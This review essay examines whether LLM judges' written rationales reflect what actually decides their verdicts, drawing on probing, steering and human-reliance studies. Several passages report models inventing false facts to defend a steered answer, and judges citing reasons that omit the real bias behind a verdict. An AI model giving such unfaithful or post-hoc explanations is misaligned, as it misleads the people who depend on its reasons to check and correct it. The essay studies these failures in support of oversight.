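The second method is probing, which here uses small classifiers to predict from a judge's activations which answer people preferred. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested it on 50 judges with the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges matched them 84.6% of the time.

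Much of that gain could come from length, because choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations. The probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. So a judge can give the wrong verdict even though its activations contain information pointing to the right one.

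This doesn't mean that the judge internally preferred the right answer, because the probe learned from human labels which patterns to look for, and the judge may not use those patterns. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that the information is present and that changing activations changes verdicts, but they don't claim that the judge used the information their probes found.

They also found that switching off the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Researchers could use the same method to check a rationale. If the judge's verdict changes when those heads are off, the order of the answers probably influenced it, whatever reasons the judge gave.

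### Can an internal evaluation steer the reasoning?

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied written reasoning, though not in models that judge texts. They looked for an internal signal of approval or disapproval, strengthened or reversed it, and examined what the model then wrote.

To find the signal, they asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then looked for the direction in which its activations varied most across the statements. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892. It also lined up closely with the difference in activations between true and false statements about the order of letters. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to combine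 "good" with "true".

They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it answered questions, a technique called steering. In one task, the model had to explain its reasoning and then decide whether one word came before another in the alphabet. When steered towards the wrong answer, it often invented a fact to support it. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

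On factual questions, steering also changed which true facts the model used. In response to a question about toads and frogs, it described their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". Either passage could look reasonable on its own. In all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, stronger steering against the truth produced more reasoning that was wrong but consistent with the answer.

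This shows that an internal evaluation can shape the reasoning, but not that it normally does, because Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from their usual state. They also steered the whole sequence, including the final answer, so the steering could have changed the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. In some factual cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model gave the opposite answer, which is hard to explain if the reasoning produced the answer.

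But other results suggest the reasoning did carry part of the effect. In the alphabet task, the estimated effect of steering was larger when the model reasoned first (6.77) than when it answered first (4.60). If the reasoning had no influence on the answer, there would be no obvious reason for the order to matter. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models. A cleaner experiment would steer the model only while it wrote its reasoning.

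Lu and colleagues say they have not yet tested multi-step logic and mathematics, where each step limits what can follow. Written reasoning is most likely to matter in these tasks.

### Does an early prediction mean an early decision?

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had two models with 8 billion parameters attempt 1,500 maths problems, half easy and half hard, and trained probes on their activations at different points in the reasoning. After only four tokens, a probe could predict with 76% accuracy whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC was 0.84, meaning it ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one 84% of the time.

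David describes this as the model's internal assessment of its own success, but the probe may mostly have detected how hard the problem was. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would be right about 76.5% of the time, which is about as often as the probe. The split between easy and hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC was still 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group, so the probe may still have been detecting it there.

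Even if a probe predicted perfectly whether a model would succeed, that wouldn't show that the model had already chosen an answer. A student can recognise that an equation is easy before working out that *x* is 7. To show an early decision, a study would have to predict which answer the model will give and show that changing the activations used for the prediction changes that answer. David's study did neither, and its models were solving problems rather than judging solutions.

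### A verdict already decided in the prose

The best evidence that a judge's verdict is settled by the time it finishes writing its reasoning comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026). Xu asked judges to check claims against evidence, write one to three sentences of reasoning, and then answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting".

Xu studied an error in which a judge picks one side of a claim that the dataset labels as conflicting. To check whether "conflicting" was a close second choice, Xu read the probabilities of the verdict tokens in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b. The chosen verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In all 57 cases of the error, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

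Xu concludes that the verdict token copies a decision already made in the prose. This fits other researchers' finding that probabilities narrow when judges reason before they score. It rules out the judge weighing its options as it writes the verdict. We still can't tell whether the decision formed in those sentences or before them, because the verdict token would look equally certain either way.

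The role of the written reasoning is also uncertain. In an earlier attempt, Xu asked for a single letter as the verdict, and the three rejected letters each had a probability below one in 20 billion. So the probabilities can be just as one-sided when the prompt allows no written reasoning. But gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so it may still have reasoned out of sight first.

Another of Xu's experiments provides better evidence that written text can change a verdict. Four judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, without giving a verdict. They then judged the claim in a new conversation that included their own list. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts should be due to the list.

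With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 18.0% of the conflicting claims, down from 29.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 30.2% to 22.1% and gpt-oss-120b from 48.3% to 38.9%, while Mistral Small 4 showed no significant change. The claim and evidence therefore didn't completely determine the verdicts of the three models whose rates fell.

Part of the lists' effect may have come from their format, though, since a column for and a column against could nudge a judge towards "conflicting" whatever they contain. GPT-5.6 Terra's results suggest this happened, because the model also called more one-sided claims conflicting (20%, up from 9%). Giving judges a list from an unrelated claim would show how much the format contributed.

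The lists also didn't determine the verdicts. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on a conflicting claim, it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. The judges may have formed their verdicts beforehand and ignored what they wrote, or they may have weighed the opposing evidence and reasonably found it weak. The dataset's labels can't show which explanation is right, because two people reviewed 20 of the claims and never both considered the same one conflicting.

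### Checking a proof and forming an impression

Written reasoning plausibly produces the verdict when a judge has to work something out, such as whether a proof is valid, and only justifies an existing verdict when the judge is reacting to something like style. The question-answering results partly support this. Reasoning changed the most answers in algebra and logic, where the model did badly without it, and the fewest in easy science, where the model was already right 96% of the time. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

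HellaSwag fits this pattern less well. Choosing the most natural continuation of a text is closer to an impression than to a proof, yet reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, so it must have changed some answers. Results on LogiQA also show that reasoning can influence answers without helping much, since it changed many of them but raised accuracy by only about one point.

For judges, the evidence is indirect. Thinking mode helped most with maths and code, as we would expect if the written reasoning helped form the verdict there. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe results may also support this, but they have another possible explanation. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to identify the correct answer, the probes scored 54.8%, barely better than the 54.5% for verdicts averaged over both orders. This could mean that the activations contain little information about which answer is correct,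 so the judge still has to work it out. But the probes did no better on HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary chat preferences. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes helped mainly where length predicted the label, and length barely predicted it on either benchmark. The low JudgeBench score may therefore have little to do with the need for reasoning.

The evidence is mixed for ratings of qualities like coherence. Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between explaining a score before and after giving it, which suggests that these ratings don't depend on a written analysis. But in one of Chen, Chu and Nakayama's dialogue-rating tests, GPT-4 scored much more harshly when it gave its reasons first, even though the reasons were similar in both orders.

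The division probably depends as much on the judge as on the task. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks studied, and that models relied on it less for easier sums. A small judge might have to write out the steps of a short proof to find the error, while a larger one could spot it at once and then write an explanation. A direct test would cut short one judge's rationales for both maths pairs from JudgeBench and coherence ratings from SummEval. If the division is real, the cuts should change many of the maths verdicts but few of the coherence scores, and the gap should be smaller for judges that can solve the maths problems without writing anything down.

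## What can a person learn from a judge's explanation?

How much a person can learn from a judge's explanation depends on whether it is a rationale or a set of generated evaluation steps, and on what they want to use it for. A rationale can be useful even if the verdict was fixed before the judge wrote it, because a reader can still check its claims. If a judge writes that the bridge summary never mentions buses, a reader can read the summary and find that it does mention them.

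### One procedure, many cases

Suppose a judge's prompt includes G-Eval's coherence steps, and the judge also writes a rationale. Before the judge has scored anything, a developer can notice that step 2 mixes coverage with coherence and delete the part about coverage. That edit corrects the prompt for every summary. But to find out why a particular summary received a score of 2, the developer needs the rationale.

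Here is an invented rationale for the bridge summary:

> The summary mentions compensation before the reader knows that a bridge is closing. Its sentences don't connect. It also omits when engineers found the cracks. Score: 2.

Anyone can check the claim about the cracks against the summary and see that it is false, since the summary gives the month as March. The mistake doesn't show that 2 is the wrong score, because the other two claims are true and would justify a low score by themselves. But a missing date would be a fault of coverage, not coherence, so the judge may be marking the summary down for the wrong quality. The rationale for this summary can therefore reveal a fault in step 2, which the developer can then fix for all the summaries.

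This works best if the developer has already decided what coherence means. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns of "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards as they work through examples. A developer who edits the steps after every surprising rationale should therefore re-score the earlier texts and set some texts aside to check the final version.

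### Three uses of a rationale

People use rationales to check claims about a text, to diagnose a judge's biases, and to revise a text so that it scores better. Each use requires something different:

| Use | What the rationale needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims about the text | The claims are true | Compare them with the text |
| Diagnosing the judge's biases | The stated reasons are the ones that determined the verdict | Change the suspected cause and run the judge again |
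| Revising the text | Acting on the reasons improves the verdict | Revise the text and run the judge again |

A rationale can be good for one use and bad for another. For example, the judge that marks down every summary under 40 words gives disconnected sentences as its reason. Its claim about the bridge summary is true, so the rationale passes the first check, but it would mislead anyone looking for the judge's biases. It might still help the writer by accident. If the writer adds linking phrases that take the summary past 40 words, the score will rise, and the writer will wrongly conclude that better-connected sentences raised it.

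Checking claims is the easiest of the three, although the effort varies. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about the cost of some books. It wrote that $100 + $90 + $90 = $295 and marked the answer of $295 correct. A reader can add the numbers, get $280, and see that both answers were wrong. In another example, a user asked for a plan based on "your second example". One assistant's second example was a Dalí painting and the other's was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 judged both as if the second example were the *Mona Lisa*, and marked down the assistant that had correctly written about Dalí. A reader has to check the previous turn of the conversation to catch that mistake.

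A judge's explanation can be true but uninformative. "Answer A is more complete" may be true of many pairs, and it gives the reader little to check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests for this by having a model grade judges' rationales. A rationale passes if it identifies a specific, substantive fault in the rejected answer or a strength that the rejected answer lacks. It fails if it contains only general praise or comments on things like formatting. The test covers only correct verdicts, so it can identify judges that are right without giving a good reason, but it can't show that a good stated reason is what led to the verdict.

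A judge's explanation can be true and still not reveal its bias. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested cited real merits but omitted the label that changed their verdicts. Bias is even harder to diagnose in some commercial models, which reason at length before answering but don't return that reasoning to the user. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, points out that a fluent assessment from such a model doesn't guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

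### What happened when people read GPT-4's judgments

Zheng and colleagues tested how people respond to a judge's reasons while collecting votes for MT-Bench. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4 about which answer was better, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's judgment, pointed out the disagreement, and asked whether the judgment was reasonable. The voter could call the judgment wrong, call it reasonable but keep their choice, or call it reasonable and change their choice.

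Voters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. So in about 41% of cases, they found the judgment reasonable but were not willing to change their choice. Zheng and colleagues take the results as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better judgments.

The experiment measures persuasion as well as quality. There was no independent record of which answer was better, so a changed vote could have been a correction or a new mistake. Voters also saw the verdict and the reasons together. Some may have changed their minds because the reasons included something they had missed, others because they trusted GPT-4 or had already found the choice close. Only people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, so votes could move towards GPT-4 but not away from it.

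GPT-4 gave opposite judgments about Japanese business etiquette, and a voter might have found either one reasonable and switched to match it. A better experiment would have shown some voters only the verdict, and others a rationale GPT-4 had written for the opposite verdict. If the opposite rationale had changed as many votes, the 34% would mostly reflect how persuasive GPT-4 was.

### Do reasons help people catch a wrong verdict?

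To answer this, researchers need cases where they know whether the judge is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) used sentences from Gemini's responses that careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The judge searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and then rated the sentence. Paid raters did the same task, either unaided or with some of the judge's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the judge had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

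When the judge was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and ratings were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the judge was wrong, the raters who saw all this did significantly worse than unaided raters. They deferred to the judge even though the website displayed warnings in several places that the judge's output could be misleading. Overall, the full explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy.

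Raters did better when they saw only the search results and quotations, which gave them evidence without a conclusion. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the judge was right. When the judge was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, which is not a significant difference.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and had become more accurate on their own. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with ratings and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate than working unaided. These results probably exaggerate the danger for an ordinary sample, because the judge was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences and deferring to it would usually have been correct. But developers tend to send people the cases where a judge is unsure, which is where Jain and colleagues found the harm.

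*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, though its explanations supported answers to questions rather than verdicts on texts. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer got 27.5% of questions right, while those given a written explanation from a language model got 47.5% right. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 89.2% of the time with an explanation and 62.5% without one. Overall, people with explanations got 72.5% of questions right, while the published figures imply that the AI alone got about 60% right.

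The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues compared explanations with no help, while the LSAT study compared them with a bare answer, which can also mislead people. An explanation might undo some of that harm and still leave people worse off than working alone. The tasks also differ. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but needs outside evidence to check a fact. Judging a summary's coherence is more like answering an LSAT question, since everything the reader needs is in the summary. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people with explanations got more than half of the questions wrong.

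*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on wrong explanations when they checked facts. As a possible remedy, it tested explanations that argued both for and against a claim. Jain and colleagues similarly showed raters two outputs that argued for opposite ratings. Raters no longer did worse when the judge was wrong, but they also did no better when it was right, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

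*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that a reviewer who sees a model's decision first will be anchored to it. Instead of reviewing verdicts, experts using its prototype decide what information a good answer must contain, and the model only checks the answers for that information. This is more like correcting the evaluation steps than reading rationales. It works better for checking definite content, such as a list of facts, than for judging coherence.

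### Does the rationale match the score?

A reader can learn about a score from its rationale only if the two agree, and sometimes they don't. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with expert graders on students' maths solutions. In two of its example cases, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score. The paper concludes that the judge had more trouble applying the marking scheme than finding errors. A teacher would have learned about those key errors from the rationales, but not from the scores.

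Zhang and colleagues studied judges that apply rubrics one criterion at a time, and had a separate model decide whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques supported the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict before the critique. Critiques also supported true-or-false verdicts more often than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings.

A judge that writes its critique after the verdict can produce reasons to fit it, so the better match doesn't mean that these critiques are more faithful. A mismatch between rationale and score is therefore more useful than a match. If the critique lists a serious fault but the verdict is "true", at least one of them needs checking, and a developer can use a program to flag these cases for a person to read.

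Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, looked at tone instead. They had ChatGPT and Llama score school essays, and used sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text sounds, to test whether harsher comments came with lower scores. Tone is a rough guide to content. "The summary doesn't say that the bridge is closing" sounds neutral but describes a serious fault, while "the wording is dreadful" might refer to a single phrase. A strong correlation between tone and score also wouldn't show that the comments had influenced the scores, since a judge could base its score on an essay's length and match the tone of its comments to that score.

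Another of their tests gives more evidence of the judges' actual reasons. Both models could reliably detect spelling and grammar mistakes, and seemed to take them into account in their scores. Human graders tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more connectives, regardless of such mistakes. So a rationale that cites poor spelling as the reason for a low score might accurately explain the model's score but be a poor guide to what a human grader would have given.

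This is a problem for any measure that uses human reasons as the standard. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) has a judge list its reasons and measures the share of a person's reasons that the list covers. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the person's, so a single vague remark can't count several times. If a person gives four reasons and the judge's list fully matches one and half matches another, the score is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. A high score shows that the judge listed much the same points as a person, which is useful for checking a text, but it doesn't show what determined the verdict.

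Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied a classifier that predicted whether a court had found a human rights violation. They used two methods to extract the passages from the case files that best accounted for its predictions. The passages scored well on faithfulness, which the researchers measured by showing the classifier only those passages and then by removing them, but they differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts gave. A judge model's explanation could also be faithful and still differ from an expert's reasons, though this study examined extracts and not written rationales.

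### Does acting on the reasons improve the verdict?

A writer who gets a low score wants to know what to change. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge's advice helps a model improve its answers to medical and scientific questions. The judge read the answer and the rubric and chose one to three improvements from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote specific feedback without seeing the rubric, and the model revised its answer once. A separate grader scored the revised answers higher on average in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

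Using a separate grader matters because a revision that scores higher only with the judge that gave the feedback may not be an improvement. But the main comparison was with the original answers, not with answers the model revised without feedback, so some of the gain may come from a second try. The judge also wrote this feedback to guide a revision. A rationale that justifies a score may be less helpful, even when everything in it is true.

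*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows how true reasons can fail as advice. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A model's explanation is that the assets are too high. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

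The explanations came from 20 language models and concerned the decisions of fixed rule systems, so Arunkumar could compute exactly which changes would reverse a decision. Here, a reason for a refusal is a set of facts that is enough to cause it, leaving aside what the person is asking for. Changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse the refusal only if those facts include at least one from every set. For the family, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation has to cite both. If all the sets share a fact, citing any one complete reason is enough.

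Three models then judged samples of these explanations, all for refusals with several reasons. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that could lead to a successful application from those that couldn't, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the judges instead rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

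Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation counts as a success if any change to the facts it cites would work. Arunkumar also tested the advice exactly as written. When three smaller models were prompted for changes the person should make, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed a usable change, but that change led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

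A judge's score can work like the housing decision. Suppose a judge gives a summary at most 2 if its sentences are either in the wrong order or disconnected. The bridge summary has both faults, but the judge's rationale mentions only the order. The writer moves the closure to the start, and the score stays at 2 because the sentences are still disconnected. The wrong order was enough to hold the score down, so the unchanged score doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. The writer would have to fix both faults to find out whether it was.

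Asking for all the reasons may help. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the share of workable explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. A developer could similarly ask a judge to list every fault that would keep the score down by itself. Arunkumar could look up the housing rules, but nobody can look up a judge's rules, so the list would still need testing. The writer can correct the listed faults, have the judge score the new version several times, and ask a person whether the text has improved.
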